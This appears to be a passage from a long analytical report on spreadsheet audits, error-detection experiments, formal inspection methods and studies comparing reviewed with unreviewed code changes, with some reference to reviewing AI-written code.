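1. The developer filled in a survey about the purpose and design of the spreadsheet.
2. Two researchers searched it for errors independently and pooled what they found. They ignored most hard-coding this time.
3. They went through every issue with the developer and classified it as an error, a poor practice or not an error.
4. They corrected each error separately and recorded how much this changed the most important result that depended on it.

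| | Number | Share of confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Issues that the researchers raised | 381 | |
| Confirmed errors | 117 | 100% |
| Errors that changed any result | 70 | 60% |
| Errors that changed a result by 10% or more | 19 | 16% |
| Errors that changed a result by more than 100% | 4 | 3% |

Of the 117 confirmed errors, 47 had no effect. For four of the 70 that did have one, the researchers could not calculate a percentage change because the original value was zero. Of the remaining 66, 47 changed the result by less than 10% and 19 changed it by 10% or more. Those 19 are 16% of all confirmed errors, and the share would rise only to 20% if all four of the other errors were also that large.

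Of the 58 errors that the researchers measured in absolute amounts instead of percentages, 24 were smaller than $10,000 and the largest was over $110 million.

The paper correctly gives the number of errors as 117, but the next sentence misprints it as 177. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) repeats the 177 and also gives the number of errors with an effect as 79 instead of 70, although the table just below shows totals of 117 and 70. With the figures in Croll's text, only 45% of errors would have had an effect.

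More than half of the 117 errors were in two workbooks from the same organisation, one with 44 errors and the other with 22. These workbooks did not distort the 60% figure, because the share of errors that had an effect was similar in those two (39 of 66, or 59%) and in the rest (31 of 51, or 61%). The 16% figure is less certain because it is based on only 19 large errors from eight workbooks. The true share could easily be 10% or 25%.

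The results look worse when counted by spreadsheet. Sixteen of the 25 (64%) had at least one confirmed error, 11 (44%) had an error that changed a result, and eight (32%) had one that changed a result by 10% or more, although errors this large were a small minority of all errors. The 64% is much lower than the 94% in the audit of 50 spreadsheets, probably in large part because the researchers this time ignored most hard-coding and counted only errors that the developer confirmed.

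### The firm with no errors

Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors, although each would have had only about a 1% chance of having none if the 117 errors had been distributed at random. Five of the nine came from one small consulting company. The researchers raised only five issues about those five spreadsheets, and none was an error. They called the spreadsheets "works of art", described the company's employees as highly educated, and said its culture "demands excellence".

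Croll calculates that if a quarter of all spreadsheets are free of errors, the chance that all five of a company's spreadsheets will be is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. This somewhat overstates how unlikely this was, because Croll singled out the company after seeing the results. The chance that at least one of the five organisations in the study would do this well is about 0.5%, which is still low enough to suggest that the company really was different. Croll suspects that its people tested every cell repeatedly, but there is no record of what they did or how much effort it took, and they may have volunteered their best work. The case does show that people can build spreadsheets in which two trained auditors find nothing wrong.

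Powell and colleagues saw no sign that organisations took more care with the more important spreadsheets they audited, although they mention a survey of users that gives some support to the idea. One of the best spreadsheets assigned nurses and doctors to shifts at a medical practice, where the worst likely mistake was to give somebody two shifts in a row, which staff would almost certainly notice. Some of the spreadsheets at a major financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions and were "astonishingly complex" and error-prone. Complexity may be part of the explanation, since important calculations are often complicated. The researchers did not measure importance, so the lack of a pattern is only an impression from 25 spreadsheets, but it is a reason not to assume that code has been checked carefully just because a lot depends on it.

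### From wrong numbers to damage

The 16% figure is the closest this research comes to a value for *m*, the share of uncaught errors that do material harm, but it has several weaknesses.

The volunteers chose which spreadsheets to submit, and people are more likely to offer work that they trust. The developers also had a large say in what counted as an error. They may have been reluctant to admit mistakes, and 264 of the 381 issues were classed as poor practice or no error. But a developer knows what a formula is for and can explain why something odd is correct. The auditors of the 50 spreadsheets had no way to get such explanations. The choice of spreadsheets and any reluctance to admit mistakes probably both made the error count too low. Their effect on the share of errors that were large is harder to guess. A developer might concede a trivial slip more easily than a $10 million one, but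 a large error is also harder to explain away once the total has been corrected.

The researchers could not check most of the input data, and an audit of a spreadsheet cannot reveal that its author misunderstood the problem. Powell and colleagues think such misunderstandings may have the most serious consequences.

The measurements also apply to a single moment. Many errors had no effect because the wrong cell in a formula happened to contain the same value as the right one. If someone changes either value, the result will be wrong. The 60% is therefore the share of errors that had an effect with the data in the spreadsheet that day, and it would be higher over the life of a spreadsheet.

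An error can change a result without causing a loss. Some of the affected cells were in parts of the spreadsheet no longer in use, and some developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but considered the answer close enough. Percentages are also a poor guide to how much money is at stake. In one workbook, the largest percentage change was 3.6%, but the largest error amounted to $13.9 million. In another, an error changed a result by 142%, but no error exceeded $272,000.

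In *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), Panko and Ordway report that two heads of spreadsheet auditing businesses, interviewed by Panko, independently estimated that about 5% of spreadsheets have "show stopper" errors. That is much lower than the 32% of spreadsheets with a 10% error, as expected if most 10% errors are survivable. The same paper cites two sources on software inspections in which about a quarter of the errors were major. None of these figures measures actual losses. For spreadsheets in use, it seems reasonable to assume that between a few percent and a quarter of the remaining errors are serious enough to do damage if someone acts on the result, and that a smaller share actually do.

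The share of errors that affect key results is probably higher in a new script that nobody has read, partly because the script acts directly on live data. Powell and colleagues suggest that spreadsheet developers watch the key results and are good at correcting errors that affect them, so the errors that remain at the time of an audit are mostly harmless. A script that a coding agent writes and runs within a minute has not had months of use in which people could correct such errors.

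## Experiments on how many errors reviewers find

An audit counts the errors that auditors find, but not the ones they miss. To measure both, researchers usually run a *seeded-error experiment*, in which they plant several errors in a spreadsheet or program that they believe to be correct and give it to people who do not know where the errors are. The *detection rate* is the share of planted errors that a reader finds. If someone then repairs the errors found properly, it is also an estimate of *r*, the share of errors that a check catches before they take effect.

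Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, planted 42 errors in a workbook that calculated a payroll, office expenses and a five-year projection. Thirteen professionals, most of them accountants, and 34 students of accounting and finance tried to find and correct the errors. The professionals corrected 72% of them and the students 58%.

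Detection depends on what readers think they are looking for. Four of the 42 errors were clerical, such as spelling mistakes, and the professionals corrected only 17% of these. Most of the professionals considered such errors irrelevant. In an earlier experiment with a nearly identical workbook, students who knew it might contain spelling mistakes found 66% of the clerical errors. Readers can also find an error but fail to repair it. One formula took its figure from the wrong cell on another worksheet. Five of the 13 professionals corrected it, and six more noticed the error but replaced the formula with another wrong one.

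Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because it is hard to deliberately invent the kind of mistake that people make without noticing. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this problem by using 44 income-statement spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors. Other students each read one of these spreadsheets and found 54 of the errors (56%) in total. This is close to the rates for planted errors, which suggests that experiments with planted errors are not badly misleading, at least for small spreadsheets.

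A company can use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain, an idea Mills proposed in 1972. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75%, and 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 40 of them, so about ten remain. More remain if real errors are harder to find.

### Fagan's inspection method

Most formal inspections follow a method that Michael Fagan developed at IBM and published in 1976. A team reads every line of a piece of code, which is typically 200 to 400 lines long. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, describes the steps and recommends the same method for spreadsheets.

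1. **Planning.** A moderator chooses the inspectors, gathers the material and schedules the meetings.
2. **Overview.** The team meets to learn what the code is for and who will do what.
3. **Preparation.** Each inspector reads the code alone. Fagan wanted inspectors only to understand the code at this point, but in many later versions of the method they also look for errors.
4. **Meeting.** One inspector, the "reader", paraphrases the code piece by piece while everyone looks for errors. Another writes down each error. The team discusses an error only as far as it needs to identify it, and leaves the solution for later.
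5. **Repair.** The errors on the list go back for correction after the meeting.
6. **Follow-up.** Somebody checks the corrections.

The team also records how long the inspection took, how many errors it found and how serious they were. Companies have kept such records for thousands of inspections, so there is a lot of data on errors per line of code.

Paraphrasing could well have exposed the error that affected the mail-order company's customer. The reader would have had to say aloud that the script deletes the older of any two records with the same surname and address, and a colleague who lives with a parent might have objected that two people can share both.

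Most software teams now use a much lighter process, in which a colleague reads the changed lines and leaves comments. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), those comments are mostly about style, minor improvements and what the code's author intended.

### How much one reader finds

Panko reports that participants in nine spreadsheet experiments, more than 1,000 people in total, found 60% of the errors on average. *Sarbanes-Oxley* reports detection rates of 51% and 66% for two experiments by Galletta and colleagues, although Panko's paper on testing gives 56% for the first. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students found an average of 63% of eight planted errors.

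A single reader usually finds 20% to 40% of the errors in software. In an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals found 23% of the planted errors. The difference from the spreadsheet results may have more to do with the tasks than with software itself. Panko's spreadsheet had only about 20 unique formulas, and the students spent around 45 minutes on it. Anderson tested 65 people with an average of almost seven years of spreadsheet experience on a set of 15 errors. They found 37%, a smaller share than students found in the other spreadsheet experiments.

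Full team inspections in industry find a larger share of errors. Boehm and Basili, drawing on many studies, put the median at 60%, with a range from 31% to 89%. McCormick reported 86%, based on the number of errors discovered later. This method overstates the share found if some errors are never discovered.

Since a single round leaves so many errors, software companies usually inspect more than once. *Sarbanes-Oxley* concludes that even several rounds remove only about 90% of errors, and tests that the companies ran between rounds probably caught some of those.

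### Do readers miss the same errors?

A reader who finds 63% of errors misses 37%. If three such readers miss errors independently, all three will miss about 5% of errors (0.37³), so together they should find about 95%.

Panko tested this by having the 60 students inspect the spreadsheet alone and then meet in 20 groups of three. The groups missed 17% of the errors, more than three times as many as independent readers would have missed.

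The meetings could have caused part of the shortfall, for example if a group talked one of its members out of a correct finding. Bishop and McDaid's students never met, so their data do not have this problem. The researchers took every possible combination of three students and counted the errors that at least one had corrected. The average was 81%, compared with the 93% expected if students missed errors independently, so the whole gap came from students tending to miss the same errors.

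| Experiment | One reader | Three readers, if independent | Three readers, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet, 60 students in real groups | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Workbook, 34 students in simulated groups | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Program, Johnson and Tjahjono | 23% | 54% | 44% |

The best of Johnson and Tjahjono's teams found 63%, as much as one average student found in Panko's much easier task.

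Readers who don't influence each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reader has a 96% chance of finding an easy error and a 30% chance of finding a hard one. One reader then finds 63% of the errors on average. Three readers find practically all of the easy errors and 66% of the hard ones, or 83% overall, the same as Panko's groups.

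A different assumption fits the same result. Suppose that 16% of errors are invisible to everybody, perhaps because all the readers share a false belief, and that each reader finds 75% of the rest. One reader again finds 63% and three find 83%. But the two assumptions have very different implications for a company that is thinking of adding more readers:

| Readers | Independent misses | Half easy, half hard | 16% invisible |
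|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 83% | 83% |
| 6 | over 99% | 94% | 84% |

Almost no one found some of the errors in these experiments. Only 2% of Anderson's readers found a date that would fail in the year 2000. Three people who each have a 2% chance of finding an error have only a 6% chance of finding it between them. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 reviewers looked for three planted defects, and only one found the third. Catching errors like these by adding similar readers would take a lot of readers.

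Adding a reader who knows something different should help more than adding another with the same knowledge. Any number of programmers could approve a payroll script that treats cents as dollars, while someone from the payroll department might notice the error at once. Researchers have tried to create such differences by giving inspectors specific scenarios to check. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) reports mixed results: several experiments by Porter, Miller and others found that scenarios helped inspectors review requirements, but two other studies contradicted them.

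Repeated reviews by one AI system can all miss the same error. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), all five AI reviews of a function with a planted bug missed the bug and raised the same irrelevant objection.

The company in the earlier illustration would have 40 damaging changes a year without any checks. One reader with a 63% detection rate would reduce that to about 15, and three readers would reduce it to about 7. If the three readers missed errors independently of each other, the number would fall to about 2. The figure of 7 understates the damage if the errors that every reader misses are more harmful than average.

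Review meetings seem to add little to the number of errors found. Bishop and McDaid note that in Panko's experiment, the groups gained only by pooling what their members had already found. Experiments with software teams suggest the same, though meetings help eliminate false alarms. A company could get most of the benefit of a group by having three people review separately and combining their lists of errors.

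### What changes the detection rate

**Reading speed.** Guides to inspection recommend reading about 100 to 200 lines an hour. In data that Panko takes from Basili and Perricone, inspectors who read 50 lines an hour found errors in 1.6% of lines, compared with 1.2% at 150 lines an hour and 0.6% at 200. Russell measured 3.7% at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750.

These figures are errors found per line, and nobody knows how many errors the code contained. They come from industrial projects, where inspectors may have hurried through simple code that had fewer errors, so some of the fall in errors found could be due to simpler code rather than faster reading. Research on proofreading, where the number of errors is easier to establish, shows that faster readers find a smaller share of them, so speed probably explains at least part of the fall.

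At 150 lines an hour, one person can read the 30-line customer script in 12 minutes. The median AI-written change at the company He and colleagues studied was 66 lines, which would take 26 minutes.

Some reviewers never look at part of the material. Bishop and McDaid found that the number of spreadsheet cells people selected for more than 0.3 seconds accounted for 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. This does not prove that a checklist of cells would help, because skilled people may simply be more thorough, but an error in a cell that nobody selects is very likely to remain.

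Splitting the material into smaller pieces may help people stay attentive. Barnard and Price reported that inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller. Panko points out that no experiment has varied module size systematically.

In Panko's 1999 experiment, students found far fewer of the errors in long formulas than in short ones. Similarly, proofreaders in one study found over 90% of misspellings in words of two to four letters, but about 75% in longer words. A dense one-line database query may therefore deserve much more review time than a typical line of code.

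Aurigemma and Panko separated planning errors, where the author had the wrong idea before typing anything, from execution errors, where the author made a mistake in carrying out a correct plan. Readers found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the execution errors, although there were only 16 execution errors.

Of the 15 errors in Anderson's experiment, a formula that left out a variable had the highest detection rate, at 58%, even though researchers often say that omissions are the hardest errors to find. Readers probably caught it because the variable was still on the worksheet, where they could see that the formula did not use it. If the author forgets a cost altogether, the spreadsheet contains no sign of it. Aurigemma and Panko complain that experimenters have planted few errors of this kind. The published detection rates may therefore be too high for code in which something important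 is missing, such as the customer script's check for open orders.

In Weller's industrial data, teams of three found errors in 1.8% of lines and teams of four in 2.8%, a gain of more than half. Adding one reader of similar ability can't explain a gain this large, because a fourth reader would add only a third to what three had found, even if no two readers ever found the same error. Perhaps the larger teams worked better together, or managers gave them code that had more errors. The experiments with groups of three are a better guide.

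**Experience.** Bishop and McDaid's professionals found more errors than the students and took less time, 28 minutes on average compared with 36. In Galletta's first experiment, experienced spreadsheet users showed no advantage, but participants rated their own experience. Bishop and McDaid's professionals did worse than the students on one simple mistake, a spending limit of 7,000 that should have been 70,000. The correct limit was in the instructions on the sheet, but only 38% of the professionals corrected the formula, compared with 58% of the students. With only 13 professionals, this difference could be due to chance.

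Daneman and Stainton asked people to proofread their own writing and that of others. After 20 minutes, people found 59% of their own errors and 76% of other people's. After two weeks, people found 83% of their own errors and 68% of other people's. Nobody seems to have tried this with code. If it works the same way, a programmer who checks a newly written script just before running it will find fewer errors than if they had waited.

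### Auditing software and testing tools

Spreadsheet auditing programs search for suspicious patterns, such as a formula that differs from its neighbors. How well they work depends greatly on the type of error. Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a company's spreadsheet, and the four programs they tried each detected between 27% and 84% of them. In Anderson's experiment, 11 such programs averaged 27%, ten percentage points less than the human readers. The programs were better than the readers at finding a number stored as text (82% compared with 15%) and worse at finding a sum that included extra cells (9% compared with 57%).

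Aurigemma and Panko tested two programs, Excel's error checker and Spreadsheet Professional, on the 97 errors that students had made naturally. Five advanced students, who already knew where the errors were, ran both programs and judged whether each error received a useful warning. In 970 judgments, they recorded five useful warnings, all from the same student. The human readers, who did not know where the errors were, found 56% of them. The researchers did not assign people to the two tasks at random, but knowing where the errors were gave the students running the software an advantage. Most of the errors came from a wrong plan, which can produce a formula with no irregularity for the software to detect.

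Auditing programs find mechanical errors quickly, but the evidence does not support using them instead of a reader. When Powell and colleagues audited 50 spreadsheets, their auditors found about 80% of the errors with software and only 18% by reading the remaining formulas. These percentages exclude any errors the audit missed. The software also went first, and many of the errors were hard-coded numbers, which a program can easily detect.

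*Auditing spreadsheets: With or without a tool?* (Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues, 2016) provides no evidence on how many errors reviewers find, because nobody in the study audited a spreadsheet. The researchers interviewed eight auditors from one firm after showing them a presentation of an unfinished program, which a company founded by Hermans was developing. Five of the eight liked its diagrams, and three liked its warnings about risky areas. One auditor said, "When you see a sheet that is green, then it will be correct", a belief that could make checking worse.

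False alarms can also do harm. Panko cites an experiment in which students with a grammar checker produced more grammatical errors than students without one, because they accepted its bad suggestions. AI reviewers vary widely in how often they raise false alarms. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), eight models wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes and caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects.

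Other tools help people test a spreadsheet by trying out inputs. "What You See Is What You Test" colors the border of each cell to show how thoroughly the user has tested its formula. In an experiment published in 2000, people who used it tested more thoroughly and were less overconfident. However, people who test thoroughly may still fail to recognize a wrong answer. Panko considers this the main obstacle to testing spreadsheets, since there is often no independent calculation to compare the result with. He also notes that people tend to choose inputs that confirm their work. Testing is easier after a change, because the old results show what should have stayed the same.

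### Ways of presenting a change

So far, experiments have mostly found that arranging code differently shifts reviewers' attention from one part of it to another, rather than helping them find more errors.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* tested the common advice to split a large change into smaller ones. The change had about 100 lines and combined a new feature for a computer game with a reorganization of existing code. Fourteen reviewers received it as one pull request and 14 as two. Out of a possible 42 defects each, the first group found 20 and the second found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Splitting reduced false alarms from six to one and did not make the review take longer. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on detection. A change of 100 lines is also small enough to read in one sitting, so the experiment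 is weak evidence about splitting a change of 2,000 lines.

Spadini and colleagues examined whether reviewers should read a change's tests before the code being tested. Ninety-two participants, mostly developers, completed 154 reviews.

| Share found | Tests first | Code first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the code | 28% | 33% |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% |
| Maintainability problems in the code | 8% | 21% |

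The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Reviewers who read the tests first found more problems in the tests but noticed fewer places where the code would be hard to maintain. A third group, which saw only the code, also found 28% of the bugs in it.

Reviewers may also tire before they reach the last file. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 developers a change with five files and planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. Half of the participants saw those two files swapped. One bug left one level of customer out of a discount, and the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of all reviewers would find it in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other bug, a missing command that caused the program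 to charge the wrong shipping cost.

The effect also seems to be small in ordinary projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) found that later bug fixes touched 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. Putting the riskiest file first is probably still worth doing because it takes no extra effort, but whichever file ends up last instead may get less attention.

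Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labeled code for longer, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts, but their eyes moved across it in similar steps, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. The code contained planted errors, but the researchers did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find more errors.

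## Reviewed and unreviewed changes in software projects

Laboratory experiments measure how many errors people find when finding errors is their only task. Everyday review, which developers fit in between other work, could be less effective. Researchers study it using the histories of software projects, which record every change, often who reviewed it, and which later change repaired it. If reviewed changes need fewer repairs than unreviewed ones, review may be the reason, but the two groups may also differ in other ways because developers chose which changes to review.

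### 87,197 changes in three projects

*Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) is the most direct comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes. It covers the office suite LibreOffice, the numerical computation program Scilab and part of the Android operating system. All three projects used Gerrit, a web tool in which reviewers approve or block a change before it enters the shared code. Bavota and Russo collected 87,197 commits (saved changes) made after each project adopted Gerrit.

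Gerrit adds an identifier to the description of every change that passes through it. Bavota and Russo counted a change as reviewed if its identifier led to a review by at least one person other than the author. They counted all other changes as unreviewed.

They then used a method called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, to find the changes that had introduced bugs. It works backwards from repairs:

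1. Find changes whose description cites a bug report. Bavota and Russo kept only reports that the project had classed as bugs and closed as fixed.
2. Take each repaired file as it was just before the repair, and list the lines that the repair altered or deleted. Ignore blank lines and comments.
3. Look up which earlier change last touched each of those lines.
4. Mark those earlier changes as having introduced the bug.

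Suppose the mail-order company keeps its customer script in such a project. Line 12, written in January, treats two records as duplicates if the surname and address match. In June, someone repairs the line by requiring the date of birth to match too. SZZ looks up the last change to line 12 before the repair and correctly marks it, the January change, as the one that introduced the bug.

| Project | Unreviewed changes | Introduced a bug | Reviewed changes | Introduced a bug | Odds ratio in the paper |
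|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 31,761 | 8,322 (26.2%) | 1,602 | 81 (5.1%) | 3.98 |
| LibreOffice | 45,763 | 2,547 (5.6%) | 5,337 | 147 (2.8%) | 2.08 |
| Scilab | 134 | 15 (11.2%) | 2,499 | 129 (5.2%) | 2.20 |

The *odds* of a bug are the number of changes that introduced one divided by the number that did not. The *odds ratio* here is the odds for unreviewed changes divided by the odds for reviewed ones. When bugs are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages of unreviewed and reviewed changes that introduced a bug. For LibreOffice, the odds ratio is 2.08 and the ratio of the percentages is 2.02.

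Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. The Android counts give an odds ratio of 6.7, not the reported 3.98. In the text, 17% of unreviewed Android changes introduced a bug, which fits 3.98 much better than 26.2% does. Another table lists 1,593 reviewed Android changes instead of 1,602, a difference that hardly matters.

The Scilab discrepancy matters more. The other table has 243 unreviewed changes instead of 134, and only 243 fits the overall total of 87,197. If none of the 109 missing changes introduced a bug, the bug rate for unreviewed changes is 6.2% and the odds ratio is only 1.2, which could easily be due to chance. The LibreOffice result is therefore the most reliable of the three. Its counts are large and agree with each other, and they show about half as many bugs in reviewed changes.

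SZZ can only find errors that somebody reported and repaired, so these percentages are not estimates of *e*, the chance that a change contains an error. They also vary greatly between projects. *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, by Yu, Cogo and colleagues, used a dataset in which 21% of 57,784 changes to the software framework Qt were defective, compared with 9% of 6,839 changes to a library from the Apache project. The ratio between the percentages for reviewed and unreviewed changes in the same project is more informative than either percentage alone.

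### Review and defects after release

A year earlier, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied whole components (directories of code) instead of single changes, to see whether those with a larger share of reviewed changes had fewer defects in the six months after a release. They examined two releases of Qt and one each of VTK, a 3D graphics toolkit, and ITK, an image analysis toolkit. Their statistical models controlled for other predictors of defects, such as a component's size, its earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it.

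A larger share of reviewed changes was associated with fewer defects in all four releases, but it significantly improved the model's ability to explain defects in only two, Qt 5.0 and VTK. The models predict at least one defect in a typical Qt 5.0 component if its developers reviewed less than 60% of changes. The 60% figure is less precise than it sounds because the researchers rounded every positive fraction up, so they counted a prediction of 0.1 defects as one.

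The paper's counts also allow a simple comparison that ignores all other differences between components:

| Release | Components with every change reviewed: share with defects | Other components: share with defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

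Fully reviewed components did much better than the others in Qt 5.1, slightly better in Qt 5.0 and worse in ITK. Some of the other ITK components may have changed very little, giving their developers few chances to introduce a defect. Only eight VTK components were fully reviewed, which is too few to conclude much.

The effect of review is hard to isolate. In Qt 5.0, for example, the serial port code had the lowest review coverage, with at most 10% of its changes reviewed, and it had many defects. But developers had written much of that code in an experimental area with lax rules, before Qt adopted the review tool Gerrit. New, experimental code would probably have had more defects than average even with review.

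McIntosh and colleagues also examined how actively people took part in reviews, using only components where every change had been reviewed. In all three releases with enough data, components had more defects if more of their changes went in without discussion. In one Qt release, components also had more defects if authors had approved more of their own changes, and in the other if reviewers had approved more changes faster than 200 lines an hour. The model for Qt 5.0 predicted up to five additional defects in components where authors approved most of their own changes.

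*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzed the Qt data, added six releases of the browser Chrome, and found that these results were fragile. Its model for Qt 5.0 explained 62% of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61% without them. The review measures that seemed to matter changed from release to release and depended on which other variables were in the model. A map of the relationships among all the variables, based on data from both projects, showed no direct link between any review measure and defects. For example, changes without discussion were more common in files that already had a history of defects.

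In one Chrome release, 18% of directories with fewer than ten reviews had a defect, compared with 70% of those with 36 or more. This correlation does not show that review causes defects, because developers review a directory more often when they change it more often, and each change can introduce an error.

Chrome requires a review for every change, and Qt's developers reviewed more than 95% of theirs, so the data in the reanalysis mostly compare more thorough reviews with less thorough ones. The reanalysis doesn't show that review is useless, because the data contain little information about what would happen without any review.

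### Unreviewed pull requests and security problems

*Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) covered many more projects in less detail: 2,881 GitHub projects with 354,548 pull requests and 464,280 issues (entries in a project's public list of problems and requests). A pull request counted as unreviewed if its author merged it and nobody had commented. There were too many issues to read, so Thompson labeled 1,097 by hand and trained a neural network to estimate how many in each project were security bugs.

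In Thompson's model, every ten additional unreviewed pull requests in a project were associated with about 3.0% more issues and 1.7% more security bugs, after adjustment for total pull requests, amount of code, number of contributors and several other differences between projects. The average project had 123 pull requests, 16 of them unreviewed. If each unreviewed pull request introduced twice as many errors as a reviewed one, reviewing those 16 would reduce a project's errors by about 12%. The reductions estimated from Thompson's model are smaller, at about 5% for issues and 3% for security bugs.

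Review could still halve errors despite the figure for issues, because many issues are feature requests, which review would not prevent. Feature requests cannot explain the small effect on security bugs, but some of those bugs will have come from code that developers added without a pull request.

Thompson then looked for projects that had suddenly begun to review their changes. In 102 projects, the reviewed share had risen from below 25% to between 50% and 75%, and in another 42 it had risen to 75% or more. Thompson compared them with 1,576 projects where it had stayed below 25%. This is stronger evidence than a single snapshot, because it takes account of how many bugs each project had before the switch. The model predicted the following numbers of security bugs for an otherwise typical project:

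| Security bugs in the earlier period | Later period, little review throughout | Later period, reviewed share rose to 50–75% | Later period, reviewed share rose to 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 11.7 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.7 | 21.1 | 27.4 |

Moderate review seemed to help projects with many security bugs, reducing the expected number by 37%, from 33.7 to 21.1. But the average project had only about 13 security bugs in the earlier period, and projects near that number did worse after adopting moderate review. The group with the most review showed no statistically significant effect.

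Thompson's explanation is that projects that adopt review also attract more users and contributors, who report more bugs. This is plausible, but it means reported bugs are a poor measure of how many errors a project contains. The model's predictions are also strange at the extremes. For a project with 2,500 issues of all kinds before adopting the highest level of review, it predicts 26,144 afterwards.

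Projects that adopted a tool that comments on changes automatically had 80% fewer issues than expected, but this result is probably misleading. It covers only eight projects, and their average number of changes fell from 863 to 292. Their average number of issues fell less steeply, from 359 to 190, so issues per change rose. The projects may have had fewer issues simply because their developers were doing less work.

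### Other reasons for the difference

If teams review the changes that look riskiest, reviewed changes start out with more errors, and a simple comparison with unreviewed changes makes review look less useful than it is. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggests that projects do select AI-written changes for review this way. In projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the unreviewed share ranged only from 8% to 14% across types of change, so this selection may have had little effect on older comparisons of human-written code.

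In some projects, trusted developers can add changes directly while newcomers need approval, so reviewed changes would come from less experienced people. Bavota and Russo cite research by Bosu in which the least experienced developers were up to 24 times as likely to submit a change with a security weakness. But careful developers may ask for a review more often than careless ones. Bavota and Russo did not adjust for who wrote each change, so it is unclear which effect was stronger.

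Bavota and Russo checked whether unreviewed changes were larger. In Android they were, which could explain part of the gap there. In LibreOffice and Scilab, reviewed changes were larger and still introduced fewer bugs, so size is unlikely to explain the halving in LibreOffice.

The comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes did not adjust for a change's age. People had three more years to find bugs in a change from 2011 than in one from 2014. If developers used Gerrit more over time, the unreviewed changes were older on average, and part of the gap reflects only how long people had been using the code.

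McIntosh and colleagues also wanted to study Android and LibreOffice, but dropped them because they could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of LibreOffice's to a review. Bavota and Russo included both projects and acknowledge that some of their "unreviewed" changes may have been reviewed elsewhere, for example on a mailing list. If review works, counting reviewed changes as unreviewed makes the two groups more alike and understates the effect of review.

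Besides supporting code review, Gerrit lets automated programs check that a change compiles and passes its tests. Changes that bypassed Gerrit may have skipped those checks, so Bavota and Russo may have measured the combined effect of review and testing. *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes*, by Schulte, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, describes the general problem. If a project uses both review and tests, and both are associated with fewer bugs, either one could be responsible, each could contribute, or they might work only in combination.

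### Mistakes in tracing bugs

SZZ also makes mistakes. Suppose someone renames a variable in line 12 of the customer script in March, without changing what the line does. When someone repairs the line in June, SZZ marks the March change because it was the last one made to that line.

Such mistakes are hard to count because researchers rarely know which change caused a bug. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, collected bug fixes in which the developers had named the change that caused the bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) reports that the basic version of SZZ marked an average of 1.96 changes per fix in that collection and 1.76 in a set of fixes to the Linux kernel. If each bug had only one cause, at least 49% of the marked changes in the first set and 43% in the second would be wrongly marked.

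If SZZ wrongly marks reviewed and unreviewed changes as bug-introducing equally often, review looks less effective than it is. Suppose that it wrongly marked 1.5% of the LibreOffice changes in each group. The true rates would be about 4.1% for unreviewed changes and 1.3% for reviewed ones, making unreviewed changes about three times as likely to introduce a bug, rather than twice as likely.

SZZ also misses some errors. If the customer script lacks a check for open orders, the repair may only add lines. SZZ then has no altered or deleted line to look up, and *AgenticSZZ* (2026) notes that the original method cannot identify any change as the cause. The comparison therefore misses many errors of omission. If reviewers are worse at noticing omissions than other errors, review reduces the total number of errors by less than the LibreOffice figures suggest.

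### Does review halve the number of errors?

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) repeats the claim that unreviewed changes are more than twice as likely to introduce bugs, and concludes that quality tends to improve when developers review changes. Studies that came after the original claim and used more controls do not confirm an effect that large. Krutauz and colleagues found no direct link between review measures and defects, and Thompson found a reduction only in projects that already had many security bugs.

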